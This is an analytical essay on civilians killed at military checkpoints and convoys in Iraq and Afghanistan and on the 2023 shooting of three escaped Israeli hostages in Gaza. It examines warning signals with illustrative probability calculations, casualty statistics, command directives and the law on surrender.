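Other people responded in ways that made the soldiers more suspicious. When soldiers signalled to Wadee Sidkin Al Kezin with a laser and a spotlight, he stopped and reversed away at speed. The patrol followed and killed him. The soldiers said he was evading them, but a driver who took the lights as an order to keep away would also reverse. Reporters from the Bureau and Channel 4's Dispatches traced his two passengers, who insisted that there had been no signs or warnings. Gregory found another case in which soldiers chased and shot a man for making a "suspicious U-turn" as he approached a checkpoint.

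Two causes could also combine in one incident. On 6 September 2008, an elderly man with cataracts drove a pickup truck towards a US convoy in Ninewah province. The soldiers shouted, waved and showed their weapons, but he apparently could not see them. When they fired warning shots, he noticed and tried to stop, but his brakes were bad and he lost control, so they shot him. It seemed to the soldiers that he had ignored four warnings in a row, although he had tried to obey the only one he noticed.

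### Why two ignored warnings may prove no more than one

Soldiers who repeat a warning assume that a driver who ignores several warnings is much more likely to be an attacker than one who ignores the first. Whether that is true depends on why harmless drivers miss warnings.

Take the earlier illustration again, in which one driver in 1,000 is an attacker and 5 per cent of harmless drivers miss a warning, but suppose now that 95 per cent of attackers ignore it, not all of them. The figures are still only illustrative. One ignored warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If each further warning is independent of the ones before it, it multiplies the odds by 19 again:

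odds of attack after *n* ignored warnings = (1 ÷ 999) × 19ⁿ

| Out of a million cars | Attackers | Harmless drivers | Chance that the driver is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that approach | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Ignore one warning | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Ignore two independent warnings | about 900 | about 2,500 | 27% |
| Ignore two warnings that fail for the same reason | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

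"Independent" means that a harmless driver who missed the first warning is no more likely than anyone else to miss the second. That might be true of a driver who glanced away for a moment, but not of the man with poor eyesight, who could not make out flags or a flare and would probably have missed any other visual signal too. The soldiers learned almost nothing from his failure to respond to the flare that they had not already learned from the flags. Even if just half of the harmless drivers who missed the first warning also miss the second, the chance of an attack rises only to about 3.5 per cent.

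Adding a different kind of warning therefore helps more than repeating the same one. A siren may reach a driver who cannot see, and a light may reach one who cannot hear. Neither helps if the driver is drunk, panicking or unable to brake, but a barrier across the lane forces nearly all of these drivers to slow down. Likewise, if a machine flashes a light twice and counts two refusals, the second flash adds less information than a different warning would.

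The real figures suggest, but cannot prove, that warnings overlapped a good deal in Iraq. The Bureau counted 801 civilians and insurgents among the dead, of whom 120, or 15 per cent, were insurgents. Many of the dead had been through three or more warnings. On the assumptions above, three independent warnings would have raised the share of attackers to 87 per cent. The gap could also come from a much lower share of attackers on the road than assumed, and from cars carrying families, each of which adds several civilians to the total. Macdonald reports a lower figure from an unnamed military intelligence source, who said that fewer than 2 per cent of about 4,000 incidents in 2005 involved a real threat. The military did not confirm this figure. It also covers incidents in which the driver obeyed the first signal, so its closeness to 1.9 per cent is a coincidence.

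Some drivers were attackers. In early 2006 a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle heading for a control point. It was full of explosives and "blew sky high," said Chiarelli, who believed that many people would have died if the soldiers had held their fire. The 13 coalition deaths in the logs understate this danger, because soldiers would probably have logged a successful car bombing separately as an attack, and because shooting stopped some attackers.

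Suppose that a bomb would kill five soldiers, that firing always stops it, and that firing on a harmless car kills one person. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack is above one in six. A chance of 1.9 per cent is far below that threshold, and 27 per cent is well above it. The gunner's decision can therefore depend on whether the second warning was independent of the first, which he usually cannot know. The rules of self-defence do not require him to make this calculation, and few people would make it calmly with a car coming at them, but the commander who chooses the signals and barriers can make it in advance.

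### Warning shots as a hazard

In September 2007 an Iraqi driver came too close to a US patrol in Baghdad. The soldiers sounded their horns, and when he did not turn away, a gunner fired one warning shot. The bullet bounced off the road and hit a nine-year-old girl. In another incident, a patrol fired three rounds from a light machine gun, and a ricochet killed a six-year-old child 250 metres down the road.

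Ricocheting warning shots injured more than 300 civilians, according to IslamWeb. That is roughly one in seven of the civilians wounded in these incidents. Some soldiers may have written "ricochet" to cover up a badly aimed shot, according to the article, but the people hit were injured either way. Such shots could injure people who were not in the suspect car and had done nothing.

Shots meant to disable a car were no safer. In June 2005, Marines in Ramadi fired at the grille of an Opel that kept approaching at 40 to 45 mph despite their hand signals, and then at the driver. Seven of the eleven people inside died, including two children. The log's writer thought the shots at the grille had travelled low through the car, where the family had put their children on the floor.

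Soldiers still relied heavily on warning shots. Captain Jonathan Shiroma, a military police spokesman, wrote that unwarranted warning shots were among the worst problems facing the US in Iraq, and told Stars and Stripes that soldiers were using them "way too often". They did work on some drivers. In February 2005, after a car bomb at a mosque, soldiers near Kalsu fired on four vehicles that had ignored a loudspeaker, and three turned round. The fourth, which was carrying an empty coffin on its roof, stopped 15 metres away with three men dead and four wounded inside.

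Under the February 2023 version of the US Department of Homeland Security's policy, as described in Adam Isacson's *CBP and Border Patrol Deadly Force Incidents Since 2020*, officers and agents may never fire warning shots on land, and may not shoot at a vehicle to warn or disable it. They may fire at a vehicle only to use deadly force against a driver who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

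This ban on warning shots protects bystanders and makes officers admit that any shot may kill, but it does not help them judge a driver's intent. In December 2021 a US officer fired four times at a car full of Russian asylum seekers that was speeding towards the San Ysidro border crossing in California. Isacson writes that Russians in Tijuana were known to be renting cars and driving at the border line to claim asylum. The officer could not fire a warning shot, but made the same mistake about intent as troops in Iraq.

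A ban on warning shots would also be riskier at an Iraqi checkpoint, where an approaching driver could be a suicide bomber and a shot was sometimes the only signal loud enough for drivers to notice. A ban makes most sense where soldiers have another loud or dazzling signal and enough distance to use it.

### What the command changed, and what followed

Commanders began tracking these incidents in July 2005, though for months afterwards US officers told journalists that no such statistics existed. Chiarelli pushed the reforms further after he arrived in January 2006. He argued that the shootings were strengthening the insurgency: "every time we do this we're creating more people that shoot at us".

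In April 2006 he ordered commanders to investigate every incident in which US troops might have killed or seriously wounded an Iraqi. The order also covered damage worth more than $10,000, according to the newsletter Inside the Pentagon. Troops received lasers to catch drivers' attention without firing a shot. New training videos explained that an erratic driver who looked like a bomber might be a distracted mother with a car full of children. The command also worked with the Iraqi Interior Ministry on a long-delayed campaign to teach drivers what to do near convoys and checkpoints. An Army traffic control handbook issued the same month quoted Lieutenant General David Petraeus telling units to "shape situations to minimise the tough calls".

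Chiarelli also wanted gunners to count the people in each car, which is valuable because it doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything. Suppose that half of harmless cars carry passengers but only 5 per cent of car bombs do. If a car has ignored two independent warnings, seeing passengers in it then lowers the chance that it is an attack from 27 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. But the gunner has to be able to see the passengers, and he can't see children on the floor of a car 100 metres away.

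The figures for civilian deaths fell, though how fast depends on who was counting.

| Period | Civilian deaths a week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 | Command figures, in Macdonald |
| 2005 | Just under 6 | Leaked logs, in Truthout |
| January 2006 | 4 | Command figures, in Macdonald |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | About 4 | Command count, in Stars and Stripes |
| Five months before the June 2006 announcement | 3.5 | Leaked logs, in IslamWeb |
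| June 2006 | 1 | Command figures, in Macdonald |
| May 2006 to December 2009 | 1.7 | 320 deaths in the leaked logs, in Truthout |

In June 2006 the command announced that deaths had dropped to one a week. Humanitarian groups asked for the data, because Chiarelli had not released a breakdown of where and how people had died, according to *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006). IslamWeb later argued that the logs disproved the claim, since they recorded 73 deaths in the previous five months. That is not quite a fair comparison, because it sets a five-month average against the rate at the end of the period. But a steady fall from four deaths a week to one would have produced about 54 deaths, so either most of the improvement came late or the command's figure was too low.

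Civilian casualties per incident fell less than the weekly totals suggest. In early 2006 soldiers killed or injured about 16 civilians per 100 incidents. The logs record 567 civilians killed or wounded in the year to July 2007, while the Army admitted to 429. With about 3,500 incidents reported in 2007, the rate was about 16 per 100 using the logs and 12 using the Army's figure. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly, but it gives little sign that soldiers were getting much better at ending an encounter without hurting anyone.

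In 2008 the number of recorded incidents fell to fewer than 1,600. New rules were partly responsible. But Iraqi forces were also taking over checkpoints, and the US military seldom reported shootings by Iraqi troops, so some shootings no longer appeared in American records.

The early fall in deaths is better evidence for the reforms. Deaths went from six or seven a week in 2005 to about four by January 2006, after the 2005 guidance but before the lasers or the order to investigate. No study separates the effect of the guidance from that of tracking, signs or drivers' growing experience. Bagwell did not publish his Threat Assessment Process until April 2008, so it cannot explain any of the early fall.

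### Can tighter rules correct a gut feeling?

Gregory doubts that clearer rules would have addressed the underlying problem. Critics such as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic blame a vague definition of hostile intent. He has some sympathy with them, but thinks they wrongly assume that soldiers decide to fire by consciously applying a rule. In the reports he read, soldiers acted on what he calls "affective judgements", fast reactions in which feeling and instinct matter as much as reasoning. These reactions reflect assumptions about race and sex, so soldiers see a "military-age male" as dangerous before he has done anything. In one case, soldiers killed a man who was wandering in the road because they mistook the raw potato in his hand for a grenade.

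Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* draws the stronger conclusion from his work that tightening the rules cannot reduce these deaths and only a change in soldiers' presumptions can. Yet the article accepts in its advice for practice that tighter rules would probably reduce killings.

The claim about feelings is well supported. Soldiers wrote of bad feelings and a tense atmosphere even when investigators had asked only for facts. The claim also fits what investigators accepted as evidence. In October 2005 soldiers in Baghdad shot a man who kept walking towards a cordon around a bomb, and the investigator wrote that the man's actions "eerily" resembled those of suicide bombers.

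The reports are much weaker evidence about race. They cover only people whom soldiers shot, not those they let through, so they cannot show whether a young man was more likely to be shot than a woman who drove the same way. Nearly everyone who approached was Iraqi, so there is no comparison by race. Iraqi forces made similar mistakes against their own people. In July 2005, Iraqi special police shot a mentally disabled man who had not stopped at a checkpoint in Baghdad. They insisted that he was a suicide bomber until his relatives rolled his body over and showed that he had no explosives. Racial assumptions may well have made American soldiers quicker to fire, but the protocol could produce this kind of error without those assumptions.

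Orders also affected how soldiers acted on their fear. The patrol that killed Gaber in his parked lorry was following new procedures, written after car bombs had killed two soldiers, that required troops to err on the side of their own safety "at all times". If written orders can lower the threshold for firing, they can also raise it. The investigator recommended changing the procedures.

Chiarelli's reforms do not directly test the clinic's proposal, because he left the definition of hostile intent alone. "I'm not trying to change the ROEs," he said. He changed what signals soldiers had when they met drivers, what they looked for, and whether anyone would ask questions afterwards. Deaths fell even though there is no sign that soldiers had come to feel differently about young Iraqi men. This counts against the Digest's stronger claim but is compatible with Gregory's narrower one, that rewriting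 the rules "only takes us so far".

Besides a sharper definition of hostile intent, the clinic wants better training, and it credits tactical directives with saving lives in Afghanistan. Several veterans who had deployed between 2003 and 2011 told its interviewers that they had received little or no training on hostile intent. A frightened gunner with three seconds left will probably act on instinct, whatever is written on his rules card. A sharper definition would help the people who plan his checkpoint and the officer who later investigates the shooting more, because they have time to consult it.

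## Afghanistan, 2008 to 2014: revised rules and their effect

Between 2008 and 2012, four successive American commanders in Afghanistan issued tactical directives telling their troops to take more care around civilians. The number of civilians these troops and their Afghan allies killed each year fell by more than half between 2008 and 2013. But deaths at checkpoints and around convoys hardly changed for the first four of those years, even though Chiarelli's 2006 reforms in Iraq had dealt with the same problem.

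### Why the Iraq lessons stayed in Iraq

Nobody in the US military was responsible for reducing civilian casualties across all its wars, according to Larry Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013). Staff worked on the problem one campaign at a time. The report found that the lessons from Iraq about escalation of force "did not appear to migrate to Afghanistan". NATO's air campaign over Libya in 2011 likewise began without the lessons that pilots had learned in Afghanistan.

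The problem was also smaller in Afghanistan, and so easier to overlook. In the first half of 2005, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys killed or wounded more than 500 civilians in Iraq. That was eight times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan, where the roads and traffic were different. Airstrikes angered Afghans the most and prompted most of the revisions to the directives.

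Commanders had no reliable figures on civilian casualties until 2009, the eighth year of the war. In August 2008 an American gunship attacked the village of Azizabad. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, first reported no civilian deaths, then five, and eventually 33. UN investigators found convincing evidence of about 90. *Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022) describes how this embarrassment led General David McKiernan to set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people with a spreadsheet. The cell was first meant to help ISAF answer accusations, but commanders later learned from its records what was causing the casualties.

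### "An amazing number of people"

In early 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, McKiernan's successor, told troops in a video conference that they had shot "an amazing number of people" in escalation-of-force incidents. To his knowledge, "none has proven to have been a real threat to the force", according to Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*. He was referring to shootings that had hurt someone during his roughly nine months in command. None of the vehicles had turned out to contain a bomb or weapons, and many had contained families. Officials in Kabul put the toll since the previous summer at 30 dead and 80 wounded, according to Richard Oppel's New York Times article, reposted by Global Policy Forum.

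A run of cases without a real attacker does not prove that the risk was zero. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Here *n* is the number of shootings, but the officials counted victims. If the 110 victims came from 20 separate shootings, the chance that a given target was an attacker was probably below 15 per cent, and if they came from 50, it was probably below 6 per cent. Both figures are below the one-in-six chance at which firing starts to save lives, under the assumptions used earlier for Iraq. Like the Iraq figures, the officials' remark probably leaves out any bombers who got through.

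McChrystal said he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to make very quick decisions in unclear situations. His spokesman said McChrystal was encouraging "courageous restraint", his term for not using force that might kill civilians unless it was absolutely necessary.

### What each directive changed

Neither the rules that President Hamid Karzai requested in 2005 nor ISAF's first tactical directive in 2007 had stopped the worst incidents before 2008. In his directive of December 2008, McKiernan was more specific about the roads. He told troops to minimise deaths and injuries in escalation-of-force engagements, mainly through better techniques and training. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, the UN credited his guidance with reducing such casualties during 2008. But the version the clinic cites is dated 30 December, so any improvement that year must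 have come from earlier orders.

McChrystal's July 2009 directive dealt mainly with airstrikes on homes. He drew on the tracking cell's data to change how troops behaved on the roads. Between 2008 and 2010, military convoys killed or injured 199 civilians in traffic accidents, and escalation-of-force incidents killed or injured another 388. McChrystal ordered troops to drive considerately. Commanders also told them to use barriers, so that cars would slow down before soldiers had to judge whether they were a threat, and gave them non-lethal ways to warn drivers. Vangjel's team had recommended barriers and better signals in Baghdad in 2005. Gregory writes that ISAF staff also worked out the safest angle for warning shots and measured walls in different areas to see whether they would stop a bullet.

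General David Petraeus issued his own version in August 2010. According to ISAF (2010), it put civilians at the centre of every decision to use force, but most of the text was secret. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement*, which relays a report from Time magazine, mentions a curb on small-arms fire at checkpoints but does not explain what it required. The same month, troops shot two Afghans who approached a medical evacuation helicopter and did not respond to warnings. One of them died. The Pentagon said the men had displayed hostile intent, but did not explain what they had done.

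In November 2011, General John Allen changed the starting assumption by directing troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian "until otherwise apparent" (ISAF, 2011). He also directed commanders to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties. The directive preserved every soldier's right to self-defence. It did not specify how much weight to give an ignored warning, so a soldier at a checkpoint could still decide that a driver's failure to stop had made hostility apparent.

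The public parts of the four directives never mentioned hostile intent. In 2012 ISAF revised Standard Operating Procedure 373, which covered escalation of force. The UN mission reported that the new version defined hostile intent, self-defence and non-lethal force more clearly, but the procedure is classified, so outsiders cannot judge the wording. Lewis found that directives worked better when they addressed the specific causes of casualties, and that some had unintentionally removed non-lethal options.

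### Did the directives work?

UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, counted deaths in "force protection" incidents, in which civilians did not heed warnings near a convoy or follow instructions at a checkpoint. The clinic compiled the figures from the mission's annual reports. They cover all pro-government forces, both Afghan and international.

| Year | Deaths at checkpoints and around convoys | Deaths from airstrikes | All deaths caused by pro-government forces | Checkpoints and convoys as a share of all |
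|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 | 552 | 828 | 5% |
| 2009 | 36 | 359 | 596 | 6% |
| 2010 | 45 | 171 | 440 | 10% |
| 2011 | 38 | 187 | 410 | 9% |
| 2012 | 14 | 126 | 316 | 4% |
| 2013 | 31 | 118 | 341 | 9% |

ISAF reported a much larger improvement, with the civilian casualties it caused falling by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2014. The study containing this figure is dated 30 May 2014, so it can cover only part of that year. The 2008 baseline is also weak, because Lewis considered ISAF's numbers reliable only from 2009.

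The two series measure different things. ISAF counted both dead and wounded, in every kind of incident, but only where its own forces were responsible. The UN's checkpoint figures count only deaths, in one kind of incident, but include people shot by Afghan soldiers and police. When an Afghan unit took over an American checkpoint, deaths from later shootings there appeared only in the UN's figures. By September 2012 Afghans were leading more than 80 per cent of security operations, according to Science (2014). In a statement published by DVIDS, ISAF then announced a 60 per cent fall in its civilian casualties for 2013 and credited its own "strict operational discipline", although the UN's total for all pro-government forces rose that year.

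The handover does not explain the whole gap. In 2013 the UN counted 118 deaths from airstrikes, while ISAF's records, obtained by the journal Science, contained 16. The Afghan air force was still small, so Afghan pilots are unlikely to account for most of the difference. The two organisations must also have disagreed about which strikes belonged to ISAF, how many people had died or which of them were civilians. In 2010 the UN's total fell by 26 per cent, but an American official told the Los Angeles Times that ISAF's own count had risen slightly (*Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise*, 2010).

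The ISAF and UN counts of checkpoint shootings agree more closely. ISAF counted 388 people killed or wounded from 2008 to 2010. If the ratio of deaths to injuries was the same as in McChrystal's first nine months, about 106 of them died. The UN counted 122 deaths, including those from shootings by Afghan forces.

Neither series adjusts for the number of troops, which makes 2010 look worse than it was, because tens of thousands of reinforcements arrived that year. If troop numbers rose by half, for example, the increase from 36 deaths to 45 was a fall of about 17 per cent in deaths per soldier. Differences of this size between years could also easily be chance. The fairest reading of the first four years is that the directives may have reduced the risk in each encounter, but did not reduce the number of people who died.

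The fall to 14 deaths in 2012 is unlikely to be due to chance. The UN mission thought it suggested greater efforts to distinguish civilians from real threats and to use non-lethal alternatives. The timing fits Allen's directive and the revised procedure, but international troops were also leaving, so they ran fewer convoys and checkpoints. The handover to Afghan forces cannot explain the fall by itself, because the UN's figures include deaths those forces caused. In 2013 deaths rose to 31, but Afghan forces caused most of them, so international troops killed at most 15 people. That lower number could be a lasting effect of the new rules or the result of fewer encounters. Distinguishing between the two would require a count of all the cars that troops stopped, including those they did not shoot at.

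The evidence on airstrikes is stronger. ISAF's records show that deaths per strike halved between 2010 and 2013, a decline that fewer flights alone would not cause.

A third measure is more favourable to ISAF than either series. Rachel Reid, who helped draft the reforms while working for Human Rights Watch, later co-wrote a report in which ISAF's share of all civilian casualties falls from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2012. Some of that fall occurred because the Taliban killed more civilians, which shrinks ISAF's share even if its troops shoot as many as before.

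### The grass-cutters in Kunar

Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), an American military research organisation. Collateral damage, in which troops hit a real target but also harm civilians nearby, was about equally common. Lewis's description of misidentification as the "primary cause" is therefore slightly too strong.

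On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week and had used a position near that spot before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander decided the four were preparing a fighting position and approved an attack in self-defence.

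An hour later the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four others. The victims were aged 6 to 17. (CNA does not explain why there were five casualties when the soldiers had seen four people.) They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles, and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass in them.

The apparent digging, the apparent weapon and the bare heads all had the same innocent cause. Someone gathering grass on a hillside bends down, carries a blade and needs a cloth, such as her head covering, to hold what she has cut. The second and third clues therefore added much less evidence than they seemed to, just as a driver's failure to respond to repeated warnings adds little if he cannot see them. Recent attacks had also made an ambush seem likely before the soldiers looked closely at anyone.

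CNA's account does not mention a warning. A warning might have corrected the mistake, since girls with sickles would probably have run or waved, but it would also have given real insurgents time to take cover. Better optics would not have alerted them. Lewis recommended sniper scopes and other long-range sights because they help soldiers tell a long-handled tool from a weapon.

### Moving the decision earlier

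CNA favours making more of the judgement before anyone has to decide whether to fire, including with autonomous weapons. Under McChrystal, units began to study the "pattern of life" in an area, using surveillance and intelligence to establish what people there normally did. A unit that knew girls cut grass on a certain ridge each May would interpret the same scene differently from one that did not. Planners also considered where to place their forces. Snipers already in position could deal with a single gunman, so the unit did not have to call for artillery or an airstrike on a house. Barriers and signs set up in advance likewise reduce the need for force at a checkpoint.

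Watching for longer does not help if the right information never reaches the person who decides. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, assuming they carried insurgents. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly going to attack. Analysts watching the video told the drone crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, and gave them a more threatening description than the analysts had. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The crew had had plenty of time to learn what was normal, but they treated almost everything they saw as consistent with their first guess.

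Most of the evidence for the remedy comes from one series of military studies. In 2010, after two earlier reports on civilian casualties in counterinsurgency, Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Petraeus called the first comprehensive assessment of the problem. They found that US forces had claimed self-defence in situations where the need for force was disputed. Lewis's office then produced a study of how forces in Afghanistan adapted (2011), an update on civilian casualties (2012) and the main text of a handbook for soldiers going to Afghanistan. The 2013 paper summarised the results. The Pentagon has released only parts of this work, so outsiders cannot check how much of the improvement came from pattern-of-life study and how much from fewer airstrikes.

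### Did restraint endanger the troops?

Some soldiers complained that the new rules made them fight with "one hand tied behind their back". This objection is serious at a checkpoint, where the soldier who waits takes the risk himself, while the benefit goes mostly to civilians and to other soldiers later on. McChrystal acknowledged in his directive that restraint would expose troops to more danger in the short term. But he saw a greater danger in a force "pre-occupied with protection of our own forces", as he wrote in the 2009 review excerpted in ICRC's *Afghanistan, Assessment of ISAF Strategy*.

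The written rules never took away soldiers' right to fire at someone who showed hostile intent, but some soldiers believed they had lost it. Sergeant Devon McGinnis, who served in Iraq in 2005 and in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, told the Harvard clinic that in Afghanistan "you couldn't really do anything" until there was a hostile act. A directive that calls for restraint without explaining hostile intent can leave soldiers less free to defend themselves than its author intended.

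Lewis found that the measures to protect civilians did not appear to increase casualties among ISAF's own forces. CNA repeats this finding but cites his paper for it, so it is not independent evidence. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* also rejects the claim that protecting civilians put US forces at great risk, because no empirical evidence supports it. That is reasonable, but a small extra risk at checkpoints would be hard to detect in a war where roadside bombs and firefights were also killing soldiers.

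Jacob Shapiro and three colleagues compared 4,000 civilian casualties with 25,000 clashes over 15 months, and found that insurgent attacks rose substantially after ISAF hurt civilians, according to Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*. ISAF used similar figures to persuade its troops. One briefing slide showed violence rising by an average of 35 per cent over the five months after an incident. According to the slide's small print, its figures counted only women and children as civilians, which left out the men whom soldiers were most likely to mistake for insurgents.

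Accounts of the size of the effect differ tenfold. RFE/RL reported that Shapiro told a Washington audience that in Helmand province, avoiding ten average incidents would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty. Gregory describes a result where avoiding a single incident with at least two civilian casualties would mean six fewer attacks over the next six weeks.

This difference matters for the soldiers' objection. Suppose again that a car bomb would kill or wound five soldiers. On the Helmand figures, each avoided incident saves a tenth of an American casualty, so holding fire makes the troops safer when the chance of a bomb is below 2 per cent (0.1 ÷ 5). On the larger estimate, with the same number of casualties per attack, the threshold is 20 per cent. McChrystal's record of no real threats is good evidence that the chance was below 20 per cent. Showing that it was below 2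 per cent would take about 150 shootings without an attacker, and his record covers only 110 victims. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that restraint led to more soldiers' deaths overall, but it doesn't prove that restraint made soldiers safer. The case for restraint is much stronger if the lives of the people in the cars count too.

### What happened to the lessons after 2014

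US forces applied the Afghan methods from the start of their campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, according to CNA, and a July 2016 executive order made them the basis of a national policy on civilian casualties. The effort declined in Afghanistan. Gregory reports that by 2018 the coalition had shrunk the team that studied civilian casualties, which left a backlog of reports, and had stopped publishing its figures. Air operations killed at least 536 civilians that year.

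The defence act for the 2020 fiscal year then required an independent assessment of the Pentagon's policies on civilian casualties. RAND, an American research organisation, carried it out with CNA. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to preserve lessons between wars and help commands apply them. Lewis had called in 2013 for someone to have permanent responsibility for the problem, and the center came close to that. The Pentagon issued a department-wide instruction in December 2023.

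In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon, under Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the center and the office that handled the policy. Congress had written the center into law in December 2022, so Hegseth could cut its staff but not abolish it without new legislation.

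## Gaza, 2023 to 2026: the killing of three hostages and shootings at the ceasefire line

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shuja'iyya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. The hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, were shirtless and had a white flag. The soldiers had to decide whether to believe signals from the people approaching, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint gives a signal and watches how the driver responds.

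The main account is *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published within two weeks. Israeli reporters added details from the investigators' briefings.

### Two shootings, fifteen minutes apart

At 9.42 on a sunny morning, a sniper one floor up in a house saw three men in the street. According to The Jerusalem Post, they were 38 metres away. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that he was looking through a narrow gap between two buildings and that a tree partly blocked his view. He fired and killed two of the men, and the third fled.

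Footage that the IDF studied afterwards showed the three hostages standing at that spot with the flag for 20 to 30 seconds. The sniper had seen the flag. He told investigators that nobody was waving it, although the official findings state that one of the hostages was. He also said he had thought it was a trap.

The battalion commander, who was in the same house, ordered his men to hold fire. About 15 minutes later he heard a man shouting in Hebrew, "help" and "they are shooting at me". He repeated the order and called back in Hebrew, telling the man to come towards the troops. *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) reported that the man was Haim. When Haim came out of a building, two other soldiers shot him dead. They had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank. Some of the soldiers were wearing earplugs after days of fighting, according to Ynet.

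Haim heard, understood and immediately obeyed the instruction. The warning met the first three conditions for success but not the fourth, that the guard must read the response correctly. The two soldiers did not know that anyone had told him to come out, so they saw an unknown man approaching from a building into which a suspected terrorist had just fled. Calling him forward was therefore dangerous until every soldier covering that ground had confirmed the order to hold fire.

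The purpose of the order is less clear. According to the official findings, commanders wanted to identify the third man. The Jerusalem Post reported that the first order was meant to let soldiers leave nearby buildings without being hit by their own side. If so, even a soldier who heard it might not have realised that the man could be harmless.

### Five days of genuine signs

The hostages had been trying to attract attention since 10 December, and Israeli troops noticed them at least three times before the shooting.

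| Date | Sign | Why the soldiers distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | A note reading "Help" in Hebrew, at a tunnel exit | It lay beside a Hamas member's identity card and looked like bait for an ambush |
| 10 December | Cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew, from a building during a gun battle | Engineers suspected that the building was rigged with explosives |
| 14 December | "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" written on a building, in drone footage | Blue barrels stood nearby, and troops had found explosives in such barrels elsewhere in the district |

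In the gun battle, soldiers killed the hostages' captors without knowing who they were. The soldiers then withdrew and called in helicopters and tanks to fire at the building. The hostages escaped and spent five days moving between empty houses about a kilometre away. A camera carried by an army dog that died in the fight had recorded the hostages' voices. Retrieving the camera was a low priority because an ambush had just killed nine soldiers in the area, and the IDF did not learn what was on it until 18 December.

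The soldiers had reason to expect tricks. The Jerusalem Post described Hamas fighters using white flags, stuffed animals and harmless-looking women to lure troops to places where others would open fire or set off a bomb. Hamas fighters had also used Hebrew. Troops had recently killed or seen about six fighters along the route the hostages probably took.

Nobody connected the note, the cries and the writing on the building. Connecting them might not have been enough, because a Hamas deception campaign would also have produced several messages in Hebrew. Commanders had better evidence. They knew hostages were probably in Shuja'iyya, and had called off strikes on places where they might be. But according to Ynet, they did not tell the soldiers in the houses, and gave them no instructions for meeting a hostage. Those soldiers were in an area designated "red", closed to Gazan civilians, so they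 assumed anyone they saw there was an enemy.

### How fake signals weaken true ones

The value of a white flag depends on how often attackers fake it:

odds that the person is sincere after the flag = odds before it × (share of sincere people who show one ÷ share of attackers who show one)

Suppose, for illustration, that sincere people and attackers approach in equal numbers, and that 80 per cent of the sincere people show a flag.

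| Attackers who fake the flag | Chance that a person with a flag is sincere | The same, if only one in 20 who approach is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 68% |
| 40% | 67% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the flag provides no information because attackers and sincere people use it equally often, so waving it more vigorously doesn't help a sincere person. The right-hand column is closer to how the sniper saw the situation. He had heard about fake surrenders and believed that nobody harmless could be there, so to him the flag was very weak evidence. Telling him that hostages might be nearby would have corrected the second belief, even if Hamas had kept faking surrenders.

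Nobody has published a count of fake surrenders in Gaza, so the share of surrenders that were fake is unknown. The Jerusalem Post notes that the IDF had taken more than 700 Hamas fighters into custody by then, and treats this as proof that white flags had worked in many cases. Some of those men may not have carried a flag, but so many prisoners would be surprising if a flag usually meant an ambush.

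A soldier who suspects a trap also has a much better reason to stay put than to fire. A lure works only if soldiers come out to meet the person, so a soldier can defeat it by staying behind a wall and ordering him to halt. The exception is a bomb under the person's clothes, but senior commanders thought the hostages' bare chests made this unlikely. They also thought that a soldier 38 metres away who saw no weapon could not reasonably have felt threatened.

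A bare chest is therefore better evidence than a flag, because an attacker can bare his chest only by leaving his explosive vest behind. Halting at a distance on command is similar evidence, because an attacker who halts gives up the chance to get close. An attacker can easily shout in Hebrew, but a conversation is harder to fake. Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, thought the soldiers should have waited another second and shouted a question in Hebrew, which the hostages would have answered.

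### Why the law protects people whom soldiers distrust

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. This protection applies if a soldier recognises the surrender or should have recognised it in the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable belief that a white flag is fake does not make an attack lawful.

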